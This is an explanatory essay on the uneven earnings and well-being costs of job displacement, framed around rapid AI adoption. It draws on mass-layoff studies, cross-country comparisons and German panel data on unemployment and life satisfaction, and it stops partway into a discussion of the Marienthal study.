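# Uneven psychological adaptability and who bears the costs of rapid AI transitions

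## What it means to adapt to a technological shock

When employers adopt a new technology, some of their workers lose their jobs. Some of these workers recover their old income and spirits within a year, while others never regain their earnings, and some lose their health. For decades, economists have tracked the pay of people who lost jobs, and psychologists have studied how far well-being recovers after bad events. Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought the two subjects together. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review from Google DeepMind, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) drew on studies of unemployed people, retirees and lottery winners to ask how people might fare if AI did much of today's paid work.

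Suppose an insurer replaces its claims department with software, and two clerks, Joan and Peter, lose their jobs on the same day. Joan worked at the head office in a large city. She has eight months' pay in the bank, and a rival insurer hires her three weeks later. Peter did the same work at a branch in a small town. He has almost no savings, no other insurer has an office within driving distance, and a year later he is still looking for work. He sleeps badly and has stopped seeing his friends.

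We can't tell whether Joan is more adaptable than Peter, because she found a new job in three weeks and he faced a year of rejections.

The word "adaptability" is used for three different things. The first is temperament, meaning how much a setback upsets a person and how quickly they feel better. The second is resources, above all savings and skills that other employers will pay for. The third is circumstances, which Peter can do very little about. These include how many vacancies are within reach, how many other people want them, and what the state pays to someone out of work. The story of the two clerks says much about resources and circumstances but nothing about temperament.

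The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If Peter has become too discouraged to apply for jobs that exist, counselling may help him. If he cannot afford a long search or retraining, he needs money. If there are no jobs for him in the town, neither will help much, and he needs an employer within reach, help with moving, or a slower transition in which fewer clerks look for work at once. A course in resilience would leave him with no more jobs to apply for, and his next failure to find work would look like his own fault.

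Researchers use this language too. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023) studies workplace closures in Sweden and describes the workers who lost little as "resilient". These workers were young, well educated, urban and employed outside manufacturing. The data included no measure of temperament. "Resilient" is harmless as a label for an outcome, but it doesn't explain why Peter is still out of work.

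The three affect one another. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites work by the economist Raj Chetty in which people with more savings felt less financial distress after losing a job and could search longer before accepting an offer. Temperament may also affect what happens to people. One theory described in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) holds that people high in neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards worry and low mood, are less happy on average and also go through more bad events. To isolate the effect of temperament, a researcher has to compare people with similar resources and circumstances, and such pairs are hard to find.

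Psychological adaptability is how far and how fast a person's well-being recovers after a shock, other things being equal. Adaptive capacity, by contrast, is the material means of getting through a job change: savings, transferable skills, age and a dense local job market. Manning and Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity for American occupations from those four factors and did not include temperament.

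### Losing a job and getting over it

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer closes or moves, or cuts the position. The official American definition, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), is limited to people aged 20 and over and also includes those whose employer had too little work for them. It leaves out people who quit for something better and people fired for poor work.

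Being displaced is different from being unemployed, which means having no job, being available for one and looking. Many displaced workers are never unemployed for long, and others stop looking and are no longer counted as unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million Americans who were displaced between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years with their employer. In January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% were neither working nor looking. An unemployment rate would therefore leave out nearly half of those without work.

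AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. It does not predict job loss. If software can draft a claims clerk's letters, the insurer may cut the clerk's post, have the same clerk handle twice as many claims, or change nothing for years because its records are disorganized. Manning and Aguirre write that exposure may often be necessary for AI to displace someone, but it is not sufficient.

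The usual measure of well-being is life satisfaction, a person's own rating of their life as a whole. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends in its guidelines that official surveys ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied", and the guidelines treat 4 or below as low. The answer is meant as a judgement, not a report of the day's mood, and the two can differ. Chan and colleagues cite research in which unemployed people felt about as good as employed people over an average day, because they spent less of it on work they disliked, but were much less satisfied with their lives. A survey of mood alone could therefore miss most of what Peter has lost.

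Hedonic adaptation is the return of well-being towards its earlier level after a good or bad event. The level to which a person is supposed to return is called the set point. As Luhmann and Intelisano recount, the psychologists Brickman and Campbell gave the idea its best-known form, the "hedonic treadmill", in 1971. People judge what happens to them against what they are used to. When life improves or worsens, that standard shifts too, and the pleasure or pain fades. In the strongest version of the theory, it always fades completely. Everyone displaced would then be unhappy for some months before recovering fully, and only the number of months would be uncertain.

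Studies that interviewed the same people year after year contradict the idea that people always return to a fixed level of well-being. Lucas (2007), in *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, lists unemployment, divorce, widowhood and disability among the events associated with lasting changes in well-being, and adds that people differ considerably in how far they adapt. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, kept the idea of a set point but argued that set points differ between people, partly because of temperament, and can change under some conditions. Researchers still dispute how common each pattern of adaptation is after job loss.

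Scarring, finally, is a loss of earnings or well-being that persists after a person returns to work. If Peter finds a warehouse job at two thirds of his old pay, he will count as a success in re-employment figures. But his pay may still be lower ten years later, and he may still feel less secure than he did at the insurer.

### Telling the effects of job loss from its causes

Comparing people who have work with people who don't is an unreliable way to measure the effects of job loss, because people in poor health are more likely to lose their jobs in the first place. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 100 of them ill. It dismisses 50 people, and because illness has slowed some employees down, 15 of the 50 are ill. On the first day after the dismissals, 30% of the unemployed group are ill, against about 9% of those still at work. Job loss has not yet harmed anyone, but a survey taken that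 day would show a link between unemployment and illness, and a careless reader would conclude that unemployment had caused the illness.

This is selection into unemployment, and drinking, a failing marriage or low mood could cause it as well as health. A snapshot of the unemployed also overrepresents people who are out of work for a long time. It includes Peter, who has been looking for a year, and probably misses Joan, who was out of work for three weeks.

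Most of the better evidence comes from mass layoffs and plant closures, because when a whole plant shuts, workers lose their jobs because of the firm's fortunes, not their own health or habits. Sullivan and von Wachter (2007) used this reasoning in *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*. Sullivan had helped develop it in a 1993 study of earnings. They used quarterly pay records from Pennsylvania to find firms that had shed a large part of their workforce, then followed the people who lost their jobs alongside similar people who kept theirs.

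In their Swedish study, Athey and colleagues identified workplaces with at least five employees that disappeared, or shrank by 90% or more, between 1997 and 2014. They excluded false closures, in which 30% or more of the staff moved together to one new workplace or moved elsewhere within the same firm. That left about 180,000 displaced workers, all with at least three years in the job. For each of them, they picked three people whose workplaces had survived but who had been about as likely to go through a closure, based on age, schooling, past earnings, industry, local unemployment and many other factors. They then compared what happened to the two groups.

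The comparison has to run over time, because the people who kept their jobs do not stand still either. Say that a displaced worker's earnings fall from 100 to 80 while those of the matched workers rise from 100 to 104. The numbers are invented, but the sum is the one that matters:

effect of job loss = (80 − 100) − (104 − 100) = −24

A simple before-and-after comparison would put the loss at 20 and leave out the missed raise. In the Swedish data, the average loss in the year after the closure was 24% of earlier earnings.

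The method is valid only if, among people matched on everything in the records, whether their workplace closed has nothing to do with how they would have fared anyway. This can fail because, as Sullivan and von Wachter point out, closures are more common among small firms, which pay less and attract different employees. In a layoff that stops short of closure, managers still choose who goes, and they may choose the least healthy. The two economists therefore also ran the comparison with everyone at the affected firms, including those who stayed, so that it made no difference whom the managers picked. The results were consistent with the main estimates, which is good evidence that selection did not produce those estimates. In the published version, *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), they estimate that death rates among long-serving men were 50% to 100% above the expected level in the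 year after displacement.

How well these findings apply to AI is less certain. Closures and relocations accounted for only 32.6% of displacements among long-tenured American workers in the Bureau's latest count. In 44.4% of cases, the employer had abolished a position or shift. Job loss through AI seems more likely to take this form, as when an insurer stays open but eliminates its claims department. People who lose their jobs this way may differ from those who lose them in a closure, and their old employer still exists and may have other openings. The closure studies are the best available guide to how job loss affects people, but they are based on a somewhat different event.

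### Nine people who lose nothing

Even an accurate average can hide how unevenly losses are spread. Suppose ten workers, each earning $50,000 a year, lose their jobs. Nine find equivalent work at once, but the tenth finds only odd jobs and earns $10,000. Their average loss is $4,000, or 8%. If ten other workers lose their jobs and all take new ones at 8% less, their average loss is the same. But in the first group one worker cannot pay the rent and the other nine need no help, while everyone in the second group has to cut spending a little.

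A government that relied on the average might send $4,000 to each member of the unequal group. The payments would add up to the group's total loss, but nine people would be compensated for earnings they hadn't lost, and the tenth would still be $36,000 short.

Well-being works the same way. If all ten rate their lives at 7 and the tenth then falls to 3, the group's average drops from 7 to 6.6. One person's rating fell by four points and the other nine didn't change, but the drop in the average looks like something people get over. This is a good reason to follow the OECD's advice and report the share of people at 4 or below along with the mean.

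The Swedish closures look more like the unequal group than the equal one, though many of the other workers lost something too. A year after the closure, 13% of displaced workers had no earnings from work, against 3% of the matched workers, so the closure had left about one person in ten without any. When Athey and colleagues ranked workers by predicted loss, the worst-hit tenth lost almost half of their earlier earnings, roughly eight times as much as the least affected tenth. Athey and colleagues counted everyone's yearly earnings, including zeros, partly because studies that look only at the wages of people who found new jobs leave out those with no earnings.

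American outcomes vary just as widely among displaced workers who did find work, which makes it hard to speak of a typical one. A companion table, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs*, covers about 1.34 million people who were back in full-time jobs in January 2026 and reported their old pay. About 369,000 of them earned at least 20% less than before, and 302,000 earned at least 20% more. These are raw counts with no matched comparison group, so we can't tell from them how much of the change the job loss caused.

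The same arithmetic applies to a technology as a whole. If it makes nine people $5,000 a year better off and one person $40,000 worse off, the group gains $5,000 overall despite the tenth person's loss. Speed may change how many people lose out this way, since a town that can find work for five clerks a year may have nothing for forty who start looking in the same month. The question about AI is therefore who bears the losses from a fast transition, why those people rather than others, and what follows for the pace of adoption and for policy.

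## How much job loss costs in earnings, and who loses most

Most of what economists know about the cost of losing a job comes from tax and payroll records, which follow large numbers of people for decades. The usual way to read those records is an event study. It lines workers up by the year they lost their jobs instead of by the calendar, and traces their pay before and after. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, ran one on American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008, using this equation:

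eᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + λₜēᵢ + βXᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + uᵢₜ

The left side is what worker i earned in year t, adjusted for inflation. The first four terms on the right describe what that worker would probably have earned without the layoff. αᵢ is a constant for each person, so that someone who always earned little does not count as having lost anything. γₜ covers anything that affected everyone's pay that year, such as a recession. λₜēᵢ lets pay grow at different rates for high and low earners, where ēᵢ is the worker's average pay over the five years before the layoff. βXᵢₜ adjusts for age, and the last term, uᵢₜ, is random variation.

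The coefficient δₖ is the average gap, in dollars, between what displaced workers earned in year k and what they would have earned in their old jobs, counting the year of the loss as year 1. It multiplies Dᵏᵢₜ, a variable that equals 1 in a displaced worker's year k and 0 otherwise. For a man who lost his job in 1985, D⁵ is 1 in 1989 and 0 in every other year. For people who kept their jobs, every Dᵏ is always 0. The variables begin six years before the loss, partly to check whether a gap already existed that early. If it did, the two groups were probably on different paths all along.

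To compare one run of yearly gaps with another, economists add each up into a present value: the lump sum that would cover every loss if the worker received it at the start and invested it. With an interest rate r and a loss Lₛ in year s,

present value = L₁ + L₂/(1 + r) + L₃/(1 + r)² + … + L₂₀/(1 + r)¹⁹

If a worker on $50,000 earns $10,000 less than he otherwise would have every year for 20 years, his shortfall is $200,000. At the 5% interest rate Davis and von Wachter use, its present value is about $131,000, or 2.6 years of his old pay. If another worker on the same pay loses $15,000 in the first year and her loss then shrinks by a tenth each year, its present value is about $100,000, or two years' pay. Her loss is larger in the first year but smaller overall, so a survey taken twelve months after a layoff can easily give the wrong ranking of who loses most.

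### Twenty years of lower pay

The best-known estimates come from Pennsylvania, which had a severe recession in 1982 and 1983. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, tracked the quarterly pay of a 5% sample of the state's employees from 1974 to 1986, keeping only those who had been with one firm since at least 1974. They separated out workers who left firms that had shed more than 30% of their workforce, because many who left healthier firms had quit. Six years after a mass layoff, these workers still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their earlier pay. The gap had barely narrowed since the third year.

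The workers' pay began to fall three years before they lost their jobs, partly because their employers were already putting them on temporary layoffs. If the three economists had used pay from only a year before the job loss as their baseline, their estimate of the loss would have been nearly 50% smaller. Colleagues who kept their jobs also did badly, so the loss is about a fifth smaller when measured against them rather than against typical Pennsylvanian workers.

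Davis and von Wachter used records covering the whole country and several recessions to study men aged 50 or under who lost a job they had held for at least three years in a mass layoff at a firm with 50 or more employees. Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less in the first year, compared with 25% less for those who lost them in an expansion. Ten to twenty years later, earnings were still 15% to 20% lower for the first group and about 10% lower for the second. In present value, the loss equaled 1.4 years of former pay when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%.

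In Germany, earnings losses after losing a job nearly double in downturns. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023), in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, found that changes in who loses their job, and at which firms, explain little of this increase. This is some of the best evidence that circumstances themselves matter, since similar people fare much worse in a bad year than in a good one.

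Workers from the Pittsburgh area lost $700 more in earnings per quarter than those from around Philadelphia, where jobs were easier to find. But Jacobson and colleagues calculate that if the whole state had had a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's, the average loss would have been only 30% smaller.

The estimated size of these losses depends heavily on the comparison group. Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who kept the same job until at least the end of 1986, a group that had some luck. Davis and von Wachter left out of their comparison group anyone who changed employer in the year of the layoff or the two years after it, and report that including people who left firms without a mass layoff cuts the estimated loss by about a quarter. *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, lists several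 studies that raise doubts about whether job loss itself does such large and lasting damage. The disagreement is partly about what to compare job loss with. Losing a job costs a great deal compared with keeping it for good, but less compared with the usual quits and dismissals that everyone else faces.

### The same layoff in seven countries

Differences in method make national studies of job loss almost impossible to compare. Published estimates of the earnings loss in France alone range from 16% to 36%, and comparing one well-known Danish paper with an Italian one would lead a reader to conclude that Danes lose more than Italians. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) therefore applied one design to the records of seven countries. They studied workers aged 50 or under, with three years in the job, who left a workplace of at least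 50 people in a year when it shrank by 30% or more. They matched each one with a similar worker who had not been through such a layoff, and kept the matched workers in the comparison even if they later changed jobs. They found that requiring the matched workers to stay in their jobs can double the estimated loss.

| Country | Earnings after 1 year | Earnings after 5 years | Employment after 5 years (percentage points) | Share of 5-year wage loss due to lower-paying employers |
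|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 | 44% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 | 51% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 | 68% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 | 57% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 | about 100% |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 | 49% |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 | 35% |

After five years, the Spanish earnings loss is nearly three times the Danish one. Much of the gap comes from people who never went back to work. Between 15% and 25% of southern Europeans who lost their jobs in 2010 had not found another five years later, and women were more likely than men to leave work permanently. Differences in workers' recorded characteristics explain little of the gaps between countries, and temperament seems an unlikely explanation. In a working-paper version, Bertheau and colleagues report that the use of active labour market policies, such as retraining and help with job search, predicts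 a significant part of the variation. With only seven countries, though, it is hard to attribute the differences to any one policy.

### Why the next job pays less

Most displaced workers find another job, but often at lower pay. One reason is that some of their skills were useful only to the old employer, such as a clerk's knowledge of one insurer's claims system. Another is that some firms pay more than others for the same worker, and a laid-off worker may lose that premium. Economists estimate it by tracking people's wages as they move between firms. Workers may also lose a job that suits them well. People often find such a match only after years of changing jobs, and a layoff makes them start the search again. Finally, new employers may take the layoff itself as a bad sign.

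Economists disagree about how much each reason for these losses matters. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) uses hours and pay reported by Washington State employers to calculate hourly wages for people who lost long-held jobs between 2008 and 2010. In the first year, nearly all their lost earnings came from working fewer hours. After five years, they earned 16% less than stably employed workers, and about 70% of that gap came from lower hourly wages.

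They then split the wage loss into parts. Worse matches between workers and employers accounted for 57% of it, and lower employer premiums for 17%. The remaining 26% was a direct effect of the layoff, which includes lost seniority, lost firm-specific skills built up over time in the job, and any stigma. Of the displaced workers, 70% had moved to firms whose premiums were at least as high as the old firm's, and most of them still took large wage cuts.

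Schmieder and colleagues find that in Germany, by contrast, moves to lower-paying firms are the main reason for the lasting fall in wages, which is larger for people who were out of work for longer. The results from Bertheau and colleagues, in the last column of the table, are closer to the German result. The premium explains at least a third of the wage loss in every country, and all of it in Portugal. The question remains open because none of the seven countries is the United States, and the Washington study covers an unusual group. Its workers had at least six years in the job, had claimed unemployment benefits at some point and had some earnings in the state every year.

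The kind of help a worker needs depends on why their earnings fell. If Peter, the small-town claims clerk, worked for an employer that paid more than others nearby, a training course won't restore the extra pay. If he lost a job that suited him well, he needs time and enough vacancies to find another.

Some of the lost earnings come from losing the next job as well. Davis and von Wachter review evidence that displaced workers have less stable jobs and more volatile pay for up to ten years, with repeated spells out of work and several changes of industry or occupation. People who quickly find a stable job in their old industry earn considerably more than those who don't, and nothing suggests that the lower earners are accepting less pay in return for security.

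### Two people from the same closed workplace

Athey and colleagues found that after the Swedish closures, workers with mid-sized earnings losses had often moved from well-paid to poorly paid jobs. For those with the largest losses, the main change was being out of work, often for years.

It was possible to predict which group a worker was likely to end up in. The method, a causal forest, repeatedly divides workers in two (those over and under 50, say), each time where the effect of a closure differs most between the two sides. It averages thousands of such sequences to predict losses for workers from closures that weren't used to build the model. The roughly eightfold gap in first-year losses is between the tenths of workers with the largest and smallest predicted losses. Over seven years, the worst-hit tenth lost the equivalent of 1.98 years' pay and the least affected tenth lost 0.36.

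Age and schooling are the strongest predictors of how much a worker loses. Young workers with a degree lost less than 10% of their earnings in the year after the closure, while the oldest workers who had not finished upper secondary school lost more than 40%. Older workers lost more at every level of schooling, and less educated workers lost more at every age. But losses varied widely within each group. The worst-hit quarter of 30-year-old graduates lost more than the least affected quarter of 55-year-olds who had left school at the minimum age.

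Even among people from the same workplace, those predicted to lose the most lost 40% of their earnings, while those predicted to lose the least lost 12%. Losses also varied by location. After adjusting for differences in who lived in each area, the quarter of Swedish areas with the largest losses had about a seventh of the population density of the quarter with the smallest, unemployment of 10.4% against 6.3%, and more than twice the share of manufacturing jobs. Hardly anyone moved away to find work, and a bad local job market did a lot of harm to people who were already vulnerable but little to those with good prospects.

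Records with no measure of temperament were thus enough to identify many of the people who would lose most, before they lost their jobs. Temperament may still explain some of the differences among people with similar records, but it isn't needed to explain why a 58-year-old machine operator in a thinly populated district does worse than a young engineer in Stockholm.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), however, report that losses depend only slightly on age and sex, in a version of the Pennsylvania study published a year later under the same title. Their sample probably explains part of this, since nine in ten of the people who left their jobs were between 26 and 48, whereas the Swedish sample goes up to 60. The effect of age also depends on how losses are measured. Men in their twenties who lost their jobs in an American recession lost four years' worth of former pay, against 2.2 years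 for men in their forties. But the younger men's former pay was low and they had most of their raises ahead of them. As a share of what they would otherwise have earned, both groups lost about 22%.

Studies disagree about whether education protects people who lose their jobs. Athey and colleagues found that it does, but Manning and Aguirre cite a 2018 study by Braga in which displaced workers with bachelor's degrees took wage cuts of 20% and high-school dropouts only 3%, presumably because the graduates' old employers had invested more in training them.

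Both findings could be right, because Braga measured wages and the Swedish team measured everyone's earnings, counting people without work as zero. Suppose 100 graduates and 100 dropouts lose jobs that paid the same. All the graduates find work at 20% less pay, while 70 of the dropouts find work at 3% less and 30 find none. Among people who find work, the graduates take the larger pay cut, but the dropouts as a group lose 32% of their earnings and the graduates lose 20%. The measure that includes people without work is better for judging who bears the cost.

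### When technology takes the work away

The layoffs in these studies had many causes. When a firm loses a contract, other firms still want its workers' skills, but that may not be true when a whole occupation is disappearing. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska used online job advertisements to measure how far the skills required in each occupation had changed, and attributed 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Displaced workers who lacked the newly required skills could not return to their old occupation, so they moved to others where their existing skills were still usable but worth less. Manning and Aguirre cite a similar finding by Neffke and colleagues that people whose next job demanded more skill caught up within seven years, while those who moved to less demanding work never did.

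*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, also from 2023, reports much smaller losses. Per-Anders Edin and colleagues followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013. They compared people who started out in occupations that later shrank with similar people in other occupations, accounting for cognitive and non-cognitive skills. On average, the decline of an occupation cost its workers no more than 2% to 5% of their total earnings over the period, although those who had been the lowest paid in their occupation lost considerably more.

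The Swedish figure is compatible with the 25% found in Pennsylvania because it covers everyone who began in a declining occupation. Many of them kept their jobs, retired or left when they chose to, so a small average can again hide a few large losses. The study suggests that an occupation can shrink over decades without ruining most of the people in it, but it is weaker evidence about an occupation that shrinks in three years.

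American telephone operators had less time. In the early twentieth century, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the national network, converting different cities at different times. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used the conversion dates to compare cities before and after the change, and linked census records to track what happened to individual operators.

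Overall employment did not fall among young women who entered the labour market after a city had switched. Growth in clerical and service work, some of it in new kinds of job, made up for the lost operating jobs. But women who were already operators when their city switched were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work ten years later.

So a labour market can adapt well even when displaced workers do not. The employment rate for young women in 1930 would have shown almost no harm from the new switches, because women just entering the labour market had never been operators and so had no experience to lose. We have no reason to think they were more resilient than women a few years older.

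### What pay records leave out

Household income can fall by less than the worker's earnings, because taxes, benefits and the earnings of other household members offset part of the loss. In the worst-hit tenth of the Swedish workers, these made up for 71% of the lost pay, against around half for the least affected. That protection weakened over the years because the government left benefit caps unchanged while wages rose. American support replaces only a modest part of the long-run loss. Studies of household spending find sizeable cuts soon after a job loss, mostly among people on low incomes, but few follow the same households for long.

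The pay comparison leaves out other harms, including some to people who did not lose a job themselves. Davis and von Wachter cite research showing that children did worse at school after a parent lost a job, and that sons earned less as adults after a lasting fall in their fathers' pay. They also examined Gallup polls showing that fear of layoffs and pay cuts rose steeply during the financial crisis among people who still had jobs. Displaced workers themselves suffer damage to their health, including higher death rates.

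Pay records also can't show how people feel about what has happened to them. Two clerks who each take a job paying 20% less than before have identical losses in the earnings data, even if one wanted shorter hours and is glad of the change, while the other accepted the only offer he had after a year of rejections.

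## Whether people get used to unemployment

Payroll records show how long a pay cut lasts. To learn whether the unhappiness lasts as long, researchers need to survey the same people every year, using the same question.

Brickman and Campbell's hedonic treadmill theory, applied strictly to job loss, predicts that the unhappiness will fade by itself. People who stay unemployed should feel better with time. Those who find work should end up as satisfied as they were before they lost their jobs. And people who have already been unemployed once should find the next spell easier to bear.

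Most of the early evidence on adaptation came from comparing different people at a single moment. In one of the most cited studies, Brickman and colleagues looked at lottery winners and people with spinal cord injuries (described in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*). Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) point out in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* that such comparisons can make a lasting loss look like a recovery. Several researchers had found paraplegics not much less happy than other people, but if outgoing people are more likely to have the accidents that cause these injuries, those who were injured may have been unusually happy beforehand.

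### The same people, year after year

Germany has run a more suitable survey since 1984. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004) used 15 years of German data on more than 24,000 people. Life satisfaction dropped sharply when people became unemployed and then moved back towards its old level, much as the treadmill theory predicts, but on average it did not fully recover, even after they were working again. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell as people who were unemployed for the first time.

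Clark and colleagues used 20 years of the German survey to ask whether people get used to unemployment while it is still going on. They estimated this equation, separately for men and women:

LSᵢₜ = αᵢ + βXᵢₜ + θ₀U⁰ᵢₜ + θ₁U¹ᵢₜ + … + θ₅U⁵ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

LSᵢₜ is the life satisfaction of person i in year t, from 0 to 10. As in the earnings equation, αᵢ is a constant for each person, so someone's natural gloominess isn't counted as an effect of unemployment. Xᵢₜ includes health, household income, marriage and current employment status. U⁰ equals 1 in someone's first year of unemployment, U¹ in the second, and U⁵ after five years or more. All return to 0 when the person finds work. If people get used to being unemployed, the later θs should shrink towards zero.

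The economists ran the same kind of test for layoffs, which included dismissals and plant closures. The table gives the change in life satisfaction after each event.

| Time since the event | Men still unemployed | Women still unemployed | Men after a layoff | Women after a layoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | −0.34 | −0.20 | +0.02 |
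| 2–3 years | −0.59 | −0.34 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 | −0.49 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | −0.34 | −0.11 | +0.18 |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | −0.15 | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Men who stayed unemployed were about as dissatisfied in their fourth year as in their first. Their drop in satisfaction is nearly as large as that from a major health problem (0.82) and well above that from separating from a spouse (0.43). The death of a spouse lowered satisfaction more at first, by about a full point, but most of that effect disappeared after two years. Women showed some signs of adapting after four years of unemployment, but few people in the survey were out of work that long, and the fifth-year figures rest on 39 observations of men and 27 of women.

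After a layoff, by contrast, both sexes seem to have recovered fully within two or three years. The two results are compatible because the unemployment columns cover only people who are still out of work, while the layoff columns also include people who have found another job. Joan, the claims clerk whom a rival insurer hired after three weeks, would appear in the layoff figures for years but might never appear in the unemployment ones. Peter, who was still looking a year later, would appear in both.

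Suppose that three years after 100 layoffs, ten people are still unemployed and each is 0.7 points less satisfied, while the other 90 are back to normal. The average loss is 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero in this survey. Clark and colleagues also held employment status and household income constant, which removes much of the harm that a layoff does by leaving people jobless or poorer. So people who lose a job and then find steady work at similar pay seem, on average, to recover, but the result doesn't mean that layoffs are harmless after three years.

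For many people, satisfaction starts to fall before the job ends. Men who would be unemployed within a year were already 0.27 points less satisfied than usual, and women 0.23. A researcher who used the last year at work as the baseline would therefore underestimate the fall, just as with earnings.

The pattern also appears outside Germany. Clark and Georgellis (2010), in *Back to Baseline in Britain*, applied the same method to 16 years of British data and found that people adapted quickly to marriage, divorce and the birth of a child, but that men adapted little to unemployment. They got a similar result from a 12-question mental health scale covering things like strain, lost sleep and lack of confidence, so the finding doesn't depend on how people interpret one question about their lives. They had too few long-term unemployed women to follow them beyond two years. They reached the same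 conclusion in the published version (2013), which used 18 years of data.

### After the return to work

Researchers disagree more about whether unemployment leaves a psychological scar on people who are working again. Chan and colleagues describe a recent American study in which Tamkinat Rauf used updated methods and found evidence against scarring. German researchers then applied the same methods to their own country and still found lower well-being at least five years after people had returned to work. The effect may differ between countries, or the results may depend on choices of method that remain unsettled.

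Richter, Brähler and colleagues (2020), in *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction*, followed a group of East Germans who were about 17 at reunification in 1990, shortly before many state-owned firms closed. Half of them had been unemployed by the age of 23. In all 16 surveys between 1996 and 2016, those who had never been unemployed were the most satisfied, and those who had been unemployed several times were the least satisfied. By 2016 only 2% were out of work, but the gap remained. Those who were repeatedly unemployed may have been less satisfied to begin with, which weakens the evidence that unemployment caused the gap.

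The gap can last into old age. Clark and Lepinteur (2024), in *I Can't Forget about U*, studied about 47,800 retired people over 65 in 29 countries, using a quality-of-life score from 12 to 48. Retirees who had ever been unemployed for six months or more scored 0.16 of a standard deviation lower, or about one point, after adjustment for schooling, childhood health and parents' occupation. Adjusting also for current income, illness and whether they had a partner reduced the gap only to 0.14, about the same as the gap between retirees with and without a partner at home. The gap was largest for people who had been unemployed between the ages of 30 and 50.

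Unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, so Clark and Lepinteur also predicted each person's unemployment from that of people of the same sex, schooling and country who were born within two years of them. A bad job market can put many people in a generation out of work whatever their personalities. The effect remained when they used this prediction. The check isn't conclusive, since a generation that entered a bad job market may have had other troubles too, but it suggests that temperament is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

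### Life satisfaction, mood and meaning

Findings on whether people get used to unemployment depend on what survey respondents are asked. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Maike Luhmann and colleagues found that unemployment lowered people's evaluations of their lives by 0.43 of a standard deviation on average. The average effect on mood was about as large, but individual results ranged from a fall of 1.09 standard deviations to a rise of 0.66.

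Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, measured well-being month by month. Germans who expect to lose their jobs normally have to register as jobseekers three months ahead, so the researchers could recruit people who were still at work. Each month, an app asked them about their lives and their sense of purpose, and prompted them six times in a day to report their mood and whether what they were doing had any deeper meaning. The researchers mainly compared 95 people who became unemployed through a mass layoff or closure with 166 whose jobs had also been at risk but who stayed in work.

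In the first month of unemployment, life satisfaction fell by 4.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and satisfaction with household income fell by 7.8. Everyone in the comparison had already known that their job was at risk, so these figures don't include any earlier drop caused by worry. None of the measures of mood or meaning changed significantly.

The sample included only 95 newly unemployed people, so this result does not rule out a fall in good mood. The estimated fall in good mood over the past week was 5.1 points, slightly more than for life satisfaction, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 11.7 to a rise of 1.5. A second analysis provides stronger evidence because it used up to two years of monthly answers and had narrower margins. It put the change in good mood close to zero, and satisfaction with leisure rose by 5 points. Life satisfaction was still 4.5 points lower and showed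 no sign of recovering over the following months. Only about 1% of the people the team invited took part, so the sample may not be typical.

In a large British study that Lawes and colleagues cite, people were about 8 percentage points less happy at work than when doing other things, and unemployed people avoid those hours. But another study they cite found that unemployed people felt worse than people with jobs during the same activities. Peter may enjoy a walk on a Tuesday morning more than he enjoyed processing claims, but less than he would enjoy the same walk if he had a job and the day off.

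If average mood barely falls during unemployment, getting used to it cannot involve much recovery in mood. The lasting effect is people's judgement that their life is not what it should be.

### What work provides besides pay

One influential explanation goes back to the early 1930s, when Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied families in Marienthal, an Austrian village that had lost its textile mill during the Depression. The villagers had far more free time than before, yet they borrowed fewer books from the library.

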